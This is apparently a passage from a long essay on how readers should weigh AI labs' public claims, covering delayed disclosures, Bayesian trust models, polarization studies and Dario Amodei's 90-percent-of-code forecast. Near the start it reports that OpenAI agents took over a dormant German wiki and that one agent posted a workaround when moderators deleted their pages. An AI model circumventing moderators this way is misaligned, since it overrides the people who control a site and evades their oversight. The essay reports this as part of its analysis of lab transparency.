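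A track record of OpenAI's public statements that summer would have contained no sign of the breach, even if every statement in it had been true. OpenAI itself may not have known about the breach for about the first eight weeks. After August 12 its security team knew, but the Australian government remained unaware for the next four weeks.

The deferrer can reply with the same facts. Government systems had not detected the breach, and Australia learned of it because OpenAI reported it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October and said the company had learned to inform others "even with partial information". That is real evidence in OpenAI's favor. But outsiders know about this omission only because OpenAI later disclosed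 what it had left out, and they can't count omissions that a lab never corrects.

How much a lab's silence should reassure a reader depends on how much she already trusts the lab. Suppose the skeptic and the deferrer both think there is a 50 percent chance that a lab had a serious incident last quarter. The deferrer thinks the lab would have disclosed 90 percent of such incidents by now, and the skeptic thinks it would have disclosed 20 percent. If the lab has disclosed nothing, the deferrer's probability of an incident falls to 9 percent, while the skeptic's falls only to 44 percent.

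One way to try to estimate how often labs disclose incidents is to look at the incidents outsiders discovered. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and when the site's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. OpenAI officials knew about the episode for weeks before Reuters reported it. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, they kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI later gave a different reason, saying that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others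 had made it public.

The deferrer should lower the 90 percent estimate in light of these cases, but can't get a reliable new number from them. Outsiders can't be the first to discover an incident that a lab promptly discloses, so a sample of outsiders' discoveries exaggerates how often labs keep quiet. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, disclosed incidents months after they happened.

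On September 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a procedure for disclosing such behavior. OpenAI released six reports with it, the oldest about an incident from October 2025. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists targets of six business days for simple cases and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. The most complex cases have no fixed deadline, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have been one of them. The Medicare breach probably would have been too, since it also affected an outside party. However, Kwon separately promised that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately.

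The procedure should shorten some delays, but OpenAI still selects what the public sees. The company warned that the six reports were not comprehensive and did not show how often such behavior occurs. Readers can learn what its models sometimes do, but they can't calculate a rate because they don't know how many cases OpenAI considered and left out.

### From benchmark scores to everything else

Suppose a lab has a long record of independent, representative benchmark claims, and 95 percent of them held up. That record is good evidence about the next benchmark score it reports, but most readers care more about its forecasts and its reports of how much AI speeds up its own research.

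A published score can be wrong because a lab's staff were careless or dishonest. A forecast can fail for the same reasons, but it can also fail because of events nobody foresaw, and reporting test scores scrupulously doesn't make anyone better at predicting those. Reports of how much AI has sped up a lab's own work are more like benchmark scores, since both describe something that has already happened. But a wrong productivity figure may never be discovered, whereas a wrong score on a public test could embarrass the lab within days.

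Even when the scores in a lab's document are accurate, its conclusions may not be. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes how OpenAI judged whether its o3 model could help novices create biological threats. OpenAI reported four tests, and the model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that o3 lacked the dangerous ability but did not explain why. Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro and published results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Outsiders could have confirmed all these scores and still had no good reason to accept the conclusions. Both models date from 2025, so the labs may explain their conclusions better now, but the example shows why a reader should judge a lab's record on scores separately from its record on conclusions.

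#### Partial pooling

However, judging each kind of claim entirely separately would go too far. If a lab had faked its benchmark scores, few people would go on trusting its forecasts. Statisticians have a compromise called partial pooling, which estimates the reliability of each kind of claim partly from the lab's record on the others. A reader can start with what the lab's other claims suggest about its forecasts, then give more weight to the forecasts' own record as it grows.

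The amount she should borrow depends on how closely she thinks the two kinds of reliability are linked. Suppose that for every point by which her estimate for benchmark scores changes, her estimate for forecasts changes by L points. If L is 0, she learns nothing about forecasts from scores, and if L is 1, the two estimates move together:

borrowed estimate = starting estimate for forecasts + L × (change in estimate for scores)

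Once the lab has n resolved forecasts, she combines them with the borrowed estimate. If she gives that estimate the weight of ten imagined cases, the result is

(forecasts kept + 10 × borrowed estimate) ÷ (n + 10)

Now take two readers who both start at 50 percent for scores and for forecasts. They see the same benchmark record and both move to 95 percent on scores. One thinks the link is weak, with L at 0.2, and the other thinks it is strong, with L at 0.8. These are their estimates for the lab's forecasts:

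| Evidence so far | Weak link | Strong link |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Long benchmark record, 95% held | 59% | 86% |
| The same, plus 1 of 4 forecasts kept | 49% | 69% |
| The same, plus 10 of 40 forecasts kept | 32% | 37% |

These readers initially agreed about forecasts. After seeing the benchmark record, they were 27 points apart, even though they agreed on every verdict and on what those verdicts showed about benchmark scores. More benchmark checks would not narrow that gap. Only resolved forecasts do, and after four of them the readers are still about 19 points apart.

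There are too few labs to measure the link by checking whether those with the most accurate scores also make the most accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's comparison covers eight. Even if outsiders knew both kinds of reliability exactly for eight labs and found a correlation of 0.5, the usual 95 percent interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.9, which easily includes both readers' views. For now, the strength of the link is a matter of judgment about how labs work.

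#### The deferrer's reply

The deferrer can give good reasons to think the link is strong. The same people often produce both the checkable and uncheckable figures in a model's documentation, using the same methods, and the same managers review them all. If those people were careless or willing to deceive, outsiders would probably have noticed it in some of the checkable figures. The staff also don't know which figures someone will later find a way to check.

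Outside testers can strengthen this argument, because a lab will find it harder to be careful in one part of a document and careless in another if outsiders help review it. In its answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI wrote that its review of models draws on work with the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, and Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior. OpenAI publishes some of their findings in its system cards. The o1 card, for example, includes METR's tests of AI research ability.

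This reply works best for figures that outsiders can't reproduce but that go through the same process as figures they can, such as a score on a private test in a system card. It works less well for the conclusions a lab draws from its scores, as the o3 example shows, and worse still for forecasts and executives' posts. OpenAI's reported GPQA score for GPT-5 held up, but Kevin Weil still claimed that the same model had solved ten open Erdős problems. The reply also does little to show that a lab discloses what it knows, since a company can document a breach accurately and still wait a month before telling the victim.

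Whatever link a reader draws between one kind of claim and another, she has to apply it to both good and bad news. A skeptic who says that accurate benchmark scores are no evidence about OpenAI's forecasts can't then cite the Medicare delay as a reason to doubt those forecasts. If a deferrer trusts everything OpenAI publishes more because the scores were accurate, the delay has to lower that trust. The skeptic could argue that the delay was deliberate concealment, which would be a reason to distrust everything OpenAI says, while accurate scores on a public test show only that OpenAI expected someone to check. He would need better evidence of intent than the delay itself, because OpenAI did report a breach that the Australian government had failed to notice.

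## Judging a lab by whether its unchecked claims sound right

The fifth step of the convergence argument requires readers to learn about a lab only from verdicts. Most lab claims never get a verdict, or get one much later, and few readers suspend judgment in the meantime. They think less of a lab when it announces something that sounds absurd to them, and a little better of it when it announces something they already believed.

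Judging a lab by whether its unchecked claims sound right follows from Bayes' rule. Reliable sources make fewer false claims, so a claim that is probably false is more likely to have come from an unreliable source. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) call this belief-based updating, and they call learning from whether claims turn out to be true outcome-based updating.

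### How trust splits and comes back together

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann published a simple model of belief-based updating in 2003. As Merdes and colleagues explain it, a source is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable one ignores the truth and says yes with probability a. Write r for a reader's trust, here the probability she gives to the source being reliable, and h for the probability she gave the claim before she heard it. Once the source has made the claim,

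new trust = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Before a source makes a claim, the reader thinks it is true with probability h. A reliable source makes the claim only if it is true, so with probability h, while an unreliable source makes it with probability a. The likelihood ratio is therefore h/a, and the reader's trust in the source rises only if h is greater than a.

In the earlier example, a lab announces that its new model can carry out a week-long research project unaided. This time, two readers both trust the lab at 0.5 and set a at 0.5. They disagree only about how fast AI will progress. The bear expects slow progress and gave the claim a 10 percent probability, while the bull expects fast progress and gave it 80 percent.

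| | Bear | Bull |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the announcement | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trust after it | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the claim after it | 25% | 92% |
| Trust if the claim proves true | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Trust if the claim proves false | 0 | 0 |

The announcement has turned the bear into a skeptic and the bull into a deferrer, although all either has learned about the lab is what it said. Unlike the readers in the earlier version, who agreed about AI but disagreed about the lab, these two started out agreeing about the lab and came to disagree because their views of AI differ.

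Verification removes the split, because once both readers know that the claim is true, their earlier opinions of it no longer matter and the likelihood ratio is 1/a, or 2, for each. The bear's trust of 0.17 was already an average over the possible results of verification. He saw a 25 percent chance that the claim would prove true, which would raise his trust to 0.67, and a 75 percent chance that it would prove false, which would lower his trust to zero.

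However, the repair works only if readers remember why their trust changed, because the verdict should replace the earlier adjustment rather than add to it. Suppose the bear remembers only the figure 0.17 and, when the claim proves true, counts it as a new success that doubles his odds. He ends at 0.29, and a bull who makes the same mistake ends at 0.76.

### When most claims stay unchecked

Now suppose the lab makes three claims on separate subjects, and the bear again gives each 10 percent and the bull 80. Their trust depends on how many of the claims outsiders have verified:

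| Claims verified | Bear's trust | Bull's trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| One | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Two | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| All three | 0.89 | 0.89 |

For the bear, each verified claim adds one bit of evidence that the lab is reliable, and each unchecked claim subtracts 2.3 bits. Outsiders would have to verify about 70 percent of the lab's claims to keep his trust from falling. They are unlikely to verify that large a share of claims about a lab's internal work.

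The bear can't reasonably go on like this forever, though. If he gave several claims a 10 percent chance and they all turned out to be true, his forecasts have a bad record, and he should give the next claim more than 10 percent. Likewise, the bull should lower her 80 percent if the claims keep failing. So verdicts can also narrow the split indirectly, by changing what the two readers find plausible, but only if the checked claims are relevant to the unchecked ones. A confirmed test score may do little to change the bear's mind about whether AI can run a research project.

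The value of *a* matters as much as the value of *h*. Setting *a* to 0.5 suits a source that has to answer a yes-or-no question, but labs choose what to announce. Almost any lab, reliable or not, will say that its new model is its best yet. If *a* is 0.9, even the bull's trust falls from 0.50 to 0.47 after a claim she thought 80 percent likely, and verifying the claim raises her trust only to 0.53.

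Few unreliable sources would risk making a spectacular claim that experts can check quickly, such as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. If a reader thought the proof had a 1 percent chance of being real, and that an unreliable source had a 1 percent chance of announcing one, the announcement alone should leave his trust in the source unchanged. If experts then verified the proof, his odds that the source is reliable should rise by a factor of 100. A reader who loses trust in a lab because its claim sounds incredible has to consider both how unlikely the claim is and how often an unreliable lab would make it.

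### Sources that are wrong on purpose

The philosopher Erik Olsson proposed a model in which reliability can take any value x from 0 to 1. A source at 1 is always right, one at 0.5 is no better than a coin, and one at 0 is always wrong. Merdes and colleagues call a source below 0.5 anti-reliable. The reader spreads her belief over all values of x, and her trust M is the mean. When the source makes a claim, she updates both her trust and her belief in the claim:

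new density at x ∝ (xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)) × old density at x

new probability of the claim = Mh / (Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h))

If the bear and the bull start with every x equally likely, the first rule gives a new trust of (1 + h)/3. The bear's trust falls from 0.50 to 0.37, and the bull's rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Both would go to 0.67 if the claim proved true and to 0.33 if it proved false. The split is smaller than in the Bovens and Hartmann model because there a false claim proves that the source is unreliable, which lowers trust to zero.

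The two models differ more if the lab then makes a second claim, which both readers beforehand think is 50 percent likely. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, the bear's estimate rises to 58 percent and the bull's to 81. In Olsson's model, the bull's estimate rises to 60 percent but the bear's falls to 37, because he now treats the lab's word as evidence against whatever it claims.

It is hard to justify believing a claim less because an AI lab made it. A reader would need some reason to think the lab is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. People who regard model releases as advertising have a reason to ignore the claims in them, but not to believe the opposite.

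### Does it make readers more accurate?

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulations in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* to compare ways of estimating the quality of one's evidence. Merdes and colleagues then extended the tests to both models. In each run, a simulated reader started with trust of about two-thirds and received ten reports from one source on a single yes-or-no question. The researchers varied how often the source was right and how often the true answer was yes, and did 1,000 runs for each combination. They calculated the Brier score of the reader's final belief and compared it with the score of a reader who never changed her trust.

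When the simulated readers started at 50 percent on the question, updating their trust barely changed their accuracy. None of them did well with a source that was usually wrong, because someone who can't check ten consistent claims can't tell whether they are all true or all false.

Readers who knew beforehand how often the answer was yes did better in some cases. Those using Olsson's model estimated the source's reliability more accurately, especially when the answer was nearly always yes or nearly always no, and they made smaller errors with anti-reliable sources. But when the source was highly reliable and the answer was nearly always the same, they did worse than readers with fixed trust, because their expectations were so strong that they virtually ignored the reports. The bear could likewise ignore a reliable lab's report of a discovery that really is surprising.

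In these simulations, the source answers the same question ten times, with a separate chance of error each time. A lab usually makes many different claims, and when it repeats one, it seldom investigates again. So the results give reason to be wary of belief-based updating, but they don't show how much it harms readers of AI news.

Merdes and colleagues also point out that a correct calculation has to consider all the reports together. A reader who carries forward only her latest figures will weight the evidence wrongly. Suppose a lab makes the same claim in three releases without new evidence, and the bear and the bull treat every repetition as new evidence. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, the bear's trust goes from 0.50 to 0.17, then 0.09, then 0.06. The bull's goes to 0.62, then 0.75, then 0.85. The second and third releases should not have changed either figure, but they widen the gap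 from 45 points to 79.

Readers of AI news can easily fall into this circle, because much of what they know about AI comes from the labs. A deferrer may find a claim plausible mainly because labs have been saying similar things for years, then trust the labs more for having said something plausible. A skeptic may find it implausible mainly because he dismissed those earlier claims, then trust the labs less for making it. Both models assume that the reader's opinion of the claim starts out independent of her opinion of the source. That holds only if she bases h on something other than the lab's word, such as her own use of AI models or outside tests.

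Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model provides a way to determine how reliable a source is without a relevant record of its past successes. The plausibility of a lab's unchecked claims is therefore a poor substitute for a track record.

### Experiments on plausibility and trust

People do revise their trust in this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave volunteers short descriptions of a speaker and a claim. In one example, a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough. Some volunteers rated how convincing the claim was, from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made it. Others rated the speaker's reliability on the same scale, before and after learning what the speaker had said.

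| Rating | Sample | Condition | Average change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 99, mostly via Lund University | Reliable speaker | +1.84 (1.37 to 2.30) |
| | | Unreliable speaker | −0.72 (−1.15 to −0.29) |
| Speaker | 131, mostly via Lund University | Expected claim | +0.45 (0.18 to 0.74) |
| | | Unexpected claim | −1.12 (−1.43 to −0.80) |
| Claim | 79, online workers | Reliable speaker | +2.23 (1.76 to 2.70) |
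| | | Unreliable speaker | −1.73 (−2.28 to −1.18) |
| Speaker | 79, online workers | Expected claim | +0.51 (0.20 to 0.83) |
| | | Unexpected claim | −0.20 (−0.64 to 0.22) |

In both samples, an unreliable speaker made people believe a claim less, which fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's. The last row is inconclusive, perhaps because of the claims used. A comparable group of online workers had rated the supposedly unexpected claims 4.31 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.96 for the Lund group. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, with a at 0.5, a claim that a reader finds almost as likely to be true as false hardly changes her trust in the speaker.

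In a final experiment with 416 people, participants read that a speaker had made an expected or an unexpected claim. They then rated how convincing they found a new, neutral claim by the same speaker, without being asked about reliability. They found it 0.64 points more convincing if the first claim had been expected. A third group, which saw no first claim, did not differ clearly from either of the other two.

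Collins and colleagues note that their participants did not know whether the unexpected claims were wrong, and were responding to a "likely track record". Readers of AI news can likewise judge a lab by how plausible each announcement sounds, long before anyone checks it. But the participants knew almost nothing about the speakers, so people who have followed a lab for years may react less to a single claim. The researchers also never revealed whether a claim was true, so the experiments can't show whether trust recovers after verification, as the models predict.

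### When several labs make the same claim

A claim that sounded implausible when one lab made it can sometimes become believable when other labs support it. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) report two experiments on this, each with 100 people from Britain and the United States. Participants put the probability that the British stock market would crash within six months at about 30 percent on average. Three economists then said, one after another, that they were certain it would.

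After the first announcement, participants thought a crash was more likely but trusted the economist less. As the second and third economists agreed with him, trust in the first economist recovered, although he had said nothing more. Participants already found growth in Norway's salmon population likely, and their trust in the biologists who claimed it changed much less.

The Bovens and Hartmann model predicts this fall and recovery. Suppose up to three labs independently make the claim about week-long research projects, and the bear and the bull start with trust of 0.5 in each:

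| Labs making the claim | Bear's probability of the claim | Bear's trust in the first lab | Bull's trust in the first lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Independent agreement thus partly substitutes for verification, cutting the gap in trust from 45 points to 16. It narrows the gap much less if the labs share a weakness. Suppose all three use the same method, so they are either all reliable or all unreliable, though unreliable labs still guess separately. After three announcements, the bear gives the claim only a 50 percent chance of being true. His trust is 0.44 and the bull's is 0.86, so the gap is still 42 points.

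Madsen and colleagues tested whether people allow for this by revealing that the three experts had studied at the same school and followed the same theories. In the first experiment, where participants also learned whether the school was good or bad, belief and trust fell more when the school was bad. In the second, belief in the crash and trust in the economists fell among the 51 people who learned that the economists shared a school of unknown quality, but not among the 49 who learned that the economists had gone to different schools.

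The participants had to be told about the shared school, though, and readers of lab claims usually have to find such links themselves. If three labs report large productivity gains, all based on surveys of their own staff, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### Readers who trust those who agree with them

Readers also learn from one another, and they may also judge one another by whether what they say sounds right. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents trying to find out whether a statement was true. The statement was true in every simulation. The agents occasionally received evidence directly, and told their neighbours what they believed once they were confident enough. Some updated their trust in their sources by Olsson's rule, and others kept it fixed. The researchers ran each version 100 times, for 50 steps each time.

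When the evidence was right 66 percent of the time, communicating agents who updated their trust were closest to the truth after about 20 steps. Communicating agents with fixed trust later overtook them, because some of the networks that updated trust had split into lasting camps whose members took the other side's statements as evidence for their own view. With highly reliable evidence, no camps formed, and agents who updated their trust reached the truth sooner. The researchers disagreed with each other about how to interpret the results.

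The simulation suggests that discussion among readers is safer for benchmark scores, which outsiders can measure well, than for claims about internal productivity, where the evidence is weak. But every agent in the simulation receives some evidence that doesn't come from others, whereas readers who can't examine a lab's records have no such evidence about its internal productivity.

Camps can form even when everyone shares honest data. In the model of O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, agents choose between an action that succeeds half the time and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Those who think the new action is better keep trying it, and all of them see the results. If they trust one another fully, they always reach a consensus, though sometimes a false one. O'Connor and Weatherall then made agents doubt results from anyone whose beliefs differed from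 their own:

credence in reported evidence = 1 − d × m × (1 − p), or 0 if that is negative

Here d is the difference between the two agents' beliefs, m is the strength of mistrust, and p is how likely the listener thought the result was before hearing the report. Suppose d is 0.6 and p is 0.75. If m is 1, the listener becomes 85 percent confident that the reported result occurred. If m is 2, her confidence instead falls from 75 to 70 percent.

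With enough mistrust, the group splits into stable camps. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) ran an extended version of the model 1,024 times for each setting and found that stronger mistrust generally produced more splits and fewer true beliefs. In some runs, the group started out divided over one question, and its members decided whom to trust by comparing views on both that question and a new, unrelated one. These groups often split over the new question too, partly along the old lines. Readers who already disagree about whether AI is dangerous could similarly come to disagree about whether the labs are honest.

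These models don't show that distrusting the labs is a mistake. Mistrust does harm in them because every agent has unbiased evidence to share, but a lab's evidence is biased if it chooses which results to publish. The models apply better to how readers treat one another and the people who check the labs. Even there, mistrust may do less harm than the models suggest. O'Connor and Weatherall describe an earlier model in which agents listen only to those with similar opinions, yet all eventually find the truth if each is drawn even slightly toward it. Readers who use AI models every day may be drawn toward the truth about what AI can do, but not about what happens inside a lab.

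Mistrust of the checkers would also undo the repair expected from verification. Von Sydow and colleagues observe that outcome-based updating treats the final verdict as certain, and they ask what justifies that certainty. If the bear and the bull trust an evaluator no more than they would trust a second lab, the evaluator's confirmation has the same effect as the second lab's announcement in the table above. The bear's trust in the first lab recovers only to 0.33, while the bull's reaches 0.65. This is most likely with checks that readers can't repeat, such as METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. A reader who finds that estimate implausible may trust METR less.

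## Disputes over whether a forecast or promise was broken

Readers who trust the same evaluators and agree on what happened can still disagree about whether a claim held. A forecast may come true a year late, or a lab may withdraw a promise before it becomes hard to keep. The third step of the convergence argument rules out such disputes by assuming that both readers accept the same verdict on every case.

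Suppose a lab clearly keeps 60 percent of its claims and clearly breaks 15 percent, while the other 25 percent end in dispute. The deferrer counts disputed claims as kept, and the skeptic counts them as broken. With the same Beta priors as before, their estimates move like this:

| Shared cases | Skeptic's mean | Deferrer's mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
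| 100 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

After n cases the gap is

(6 + 0.25n)/(10 + n)

The 6 comes from the readers' priors, and its effect shrinks as cases accumulate. More cases don't reduce the 0.25, which comes from the disputed claims. After a thousand cases, each estimate has a standard deviation of at most 1.5 percentage points, so both readers are nearly certain of their estimates even though the two are 25 points apart.

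The two readers' estimates would converge if they used the same rule for disputed claims. Both estimates would tend to 0.80 if they left those claims out, and to 0.725 if they gave them half credit. But the shared rule could still be wrong. If a reader thinks that a share s of the disputed claims really held, her estimate should tend to 0.60 + 0.25s. Two readers' estimates will then end up within five percentage points of each other only if their values of s differ by less than 0.2.

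### Judging disputed cases by current trust

A reader may judge each disputed case by how much she trusts the lab at the time, rather than by a fixed rule. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson 2017) models this behavior. In the model, one of two things is true, and each piece of evidence either favors one of them or is ambiguous. Ambiguous evidence is equally common either way, so a strict Bayesian would ignore it. The reader in the model instead takes it to favor whatever she already thinks more likely, and afterwards remembers only that interpretation. Her prior therefore counts twice, once when she interprets the evidence and again when she updates on it.

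Their worked example can be applied to a lab that is either reliable or unreliable. A clearly kept claim doubles the odds that the lab is reliable, and a clearly broken one halves them. The deferrer starts out 75 percent confident that the lab is reliable, and the skeptic starts out 25 percent confident.

| Next case | Deferrer | Skeptic | Deferrer, ignoring disputes | Skeptic, ignoring disputes |
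|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Kept | 86% | 40% | 86% | 40% |
| Disputed | 92% | 25% | 86% | 40% |
| Disputed | 96% | 14% | 86% | 40% |
| Broken | 92% | 8% | 75% | 25% |
| Kept | 96% | 14% | 86% | 40% |
| Disputed | 98% | 8% | 86% | 40% |
| Kept | 99% | 14% | 92% | 57% |

The lab clearly kept three claims and broke one. If the skeptic had ignored the disputed cases, he would now lean slightly toward trusting the lab. Because he counted them, he ends up more suspicious than he began.

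Fryer and colleagues prove that two such readers can become permanently certain of opposite conclusions if the ambiguous share of the evidence is greater than

(p − ½)/p

where p is the share of the clear evidence that points to the truth. The condition amounts to saying that clear evidence for the truth makes up less than half of everything the readers see. For a reliable lab, that means it clearly keeps fewer than half of its claims.

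The record at the start of this section passes that test, because the lab clearly keeps 60 percent of its claims. Suppose the skeptic in the Beta model counts a disputed claim as broken only while his estimate is below 0.5. On average he reaches 0.5 after 30 cases, and then he starts counting disputed claims as kept, so his estimate moves toward 0.85, as the deferrer's does. If the lab had clearly kept only 45 percent and clearly broken 30 percent, his estimate would never reach 0.5. He would end at 0.45 and the deferrer at 0.70. So a skeptic who still counts every disputed claim as broken after a hundred cases of the better record is more stubborn than the skeptic in the model.

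The order of the cases also affects what such a reader concludes. In a version of the model with numerical evidence, if the prior and each observation are equally noisy, the prior keeps half of the total weight no matter how many observations follow. The first observation keeps a sixth and the second a twelfth. A reader who took a side in the first famous dispute about a lab may therefore judge many later disputes in light of that one.

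To test the idea, Fryer and colleagues showed 608 people recruited online short summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty. For each topic, two summaries pointed one way, two pointed the other way, and two fell in between. Participants stated their views, rated what each summary showed, and stated their views again. Those with the most opposed views rated the same summaries 0.8 standard deviations apart. More than half of the participants also moved further from the average view on at least one topic. This is weaker evidence, because people whose answers drifted at random would have a good chance of moving that way on at least one of two topics.

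The researchers concede that no experiment can rule out a Bayesian explanation, because participants may hold background beliefs that nobody asked about. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) goes further and argues that this kind of bias is consistent with ordinary Bayesian updating. To justify a reading of a lab's record, though, the background belief would have to be about the disputed case itself. A skeptic can count a forecast against a lab if he has a specific reason to think the lab worded it evasively, but if his only reason is that he distrusts the lab, he is using his prior twice.

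Ignoring disputes is right only if reliable and unreliable labs get into them equally often. An unreliable lab may word its claims vaguely so that it can deny having broken them. If 30 percent of such a lab's claims end in dispute, compared with 10 percent of a reliable lab's, each dispute cuts the odds that a lab is reliable to a third of what they were, whichever side is right. The skeptic and the deferrer can both make that adjustment, as long as they allow for critics examining some labs more closely than others.

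### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code "in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

The deadline for Amodei's forecast fell in September 2025. He had not said whose code he meant or how to count it, and whether the forecast came true depends on both.

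| Reading of "the code" | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | Google reported over 25% and Microsoft 20–30% of their own code | Missed by a wide margin |
| All lines merged at Anthropic | Greenblatt's estimate: about 50% | Missed |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Greenblatt's estimate: closer to 90% than 50% | Perhaps met |
| Lines merged by some Anthropic teams | Greenblatt's estimate: around 90% on a minority of teams | Met |

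A line is merged when it enters a code base that other employees may use. The Google and Microsoft figures come from ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*, which judged after six months that the forecast was nowhere near coming true. Both figures were several months old by then, but they were so far below 90 percent that their age hardly matters. In January, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) cited a study in *Science* that put the AI-written share of Python functions on GitHub at about 29 percent in the United States.

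Greenblatt's estimates, which he published through Redwood Research in October 2025, are harder to check because he relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He called it charitable to apply the forecast only to Anthropic. A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that Anthropic was the most favorable case, since companies doing routine work might use AI for a larger share of their code. On the same forum, jessicata graded the forecast "false in the relevant sense" and rejected lines of code as a measure, to which the commenter replied that lines are a natural way to measure an amount of code.

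Amodei defended the forecast twice that autumn. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude was writing 90 percent of all code at Anthropic, Amodei answered that it was doing so on many teams, but "not uniformly". That claim was narrower than his original forecast, which had referred to "the code".

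#### How much the miss should count

Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should cost Amodei. He took "three to six months" to mean about a 65 percent chance within six months, which leaves 35 percent for a miss. He had expected a miss himself, and guessed that he had won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. That would be right if he had given the miss a probability of about 75 percent:

log₂(0.75/0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits

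Even someone certain of a miss would have gained only 1.5 bits. A reader who had thought the two men equally good forecasters should now favor Greenblatt by about two to one, a modest change for such a famous miss.

Amodei's October statement to Benioff belongs in a different part of the record because it was a claim about a result, and he could have looked up the figure. Greenblatt was more concerned that Amodei would not admit the error than that he had been too optimistic. Amodei did partly correct the statement within moments, though many news reports left that out, so a fair entry would record both the false statement and the partial correction.

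#### Anthropic's later figures

Anthropic's figures have risen since, though not consistently. According to Nolan, in January 2026 a company spokesperson gave a range of 70 to 90 percent for the whole company. Boris Cherny, who leads its coding product Claude Code, put it at "pretty much 100%". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of merged code in May. In October the company filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that the filing puts Claude's share of code contributions in September at more than 90 percent.

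Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so a company has more reason to be careful there than in an interview. But Infobae points out that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution in the document and warns investors that no third party has verified several of its internal metrics. Anthropic also says in the filing that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If engineers wrote a tenth of that by hand, they would each be writing more than four times the 2024 average, although the company says they increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead. Either Claude's share is well above 90 percent or the two figures count different things.

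If contributions are roughly the same as merged code, Anthropic probably passed 90 percent between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after the forecast. Greenblatt had expected it to take nine to fifteen months, so he may also have been somewhat too optimistic.

A high share may also mean less than it seems. If a programmer writes 100 lines a day and an AI model adds 900 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would have bothered to write before, the AI writes 90 percent of the code without replacing any of the programmer's. Several readers made this point in comments on a copy of the Redwood Research post at GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, and one quoted an Anthropic employee as saying that most of the work happens in the remaining 10 percent. Daring Fireball viewed the same fact more favorably, arguing that the programs nobody would otherwise have written are the revolutionary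 part. That is a good argument about the importance of AI coding, but it doesn't affect whether Amodei's date was right.

### Powerful AI, a research intern and a prize problem

Anthropic has also forecast "powerful AI", which Amodei describes as a country of geniuses in a datacenter. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. Greenblatt compares three versions of the forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. In a March 2025 blog post, Anthropic wrote "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and cited Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei had written in the essay only that it could come as early as 2026, or take much longer. The blog post announced recommendations to the US government, in which Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could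 emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

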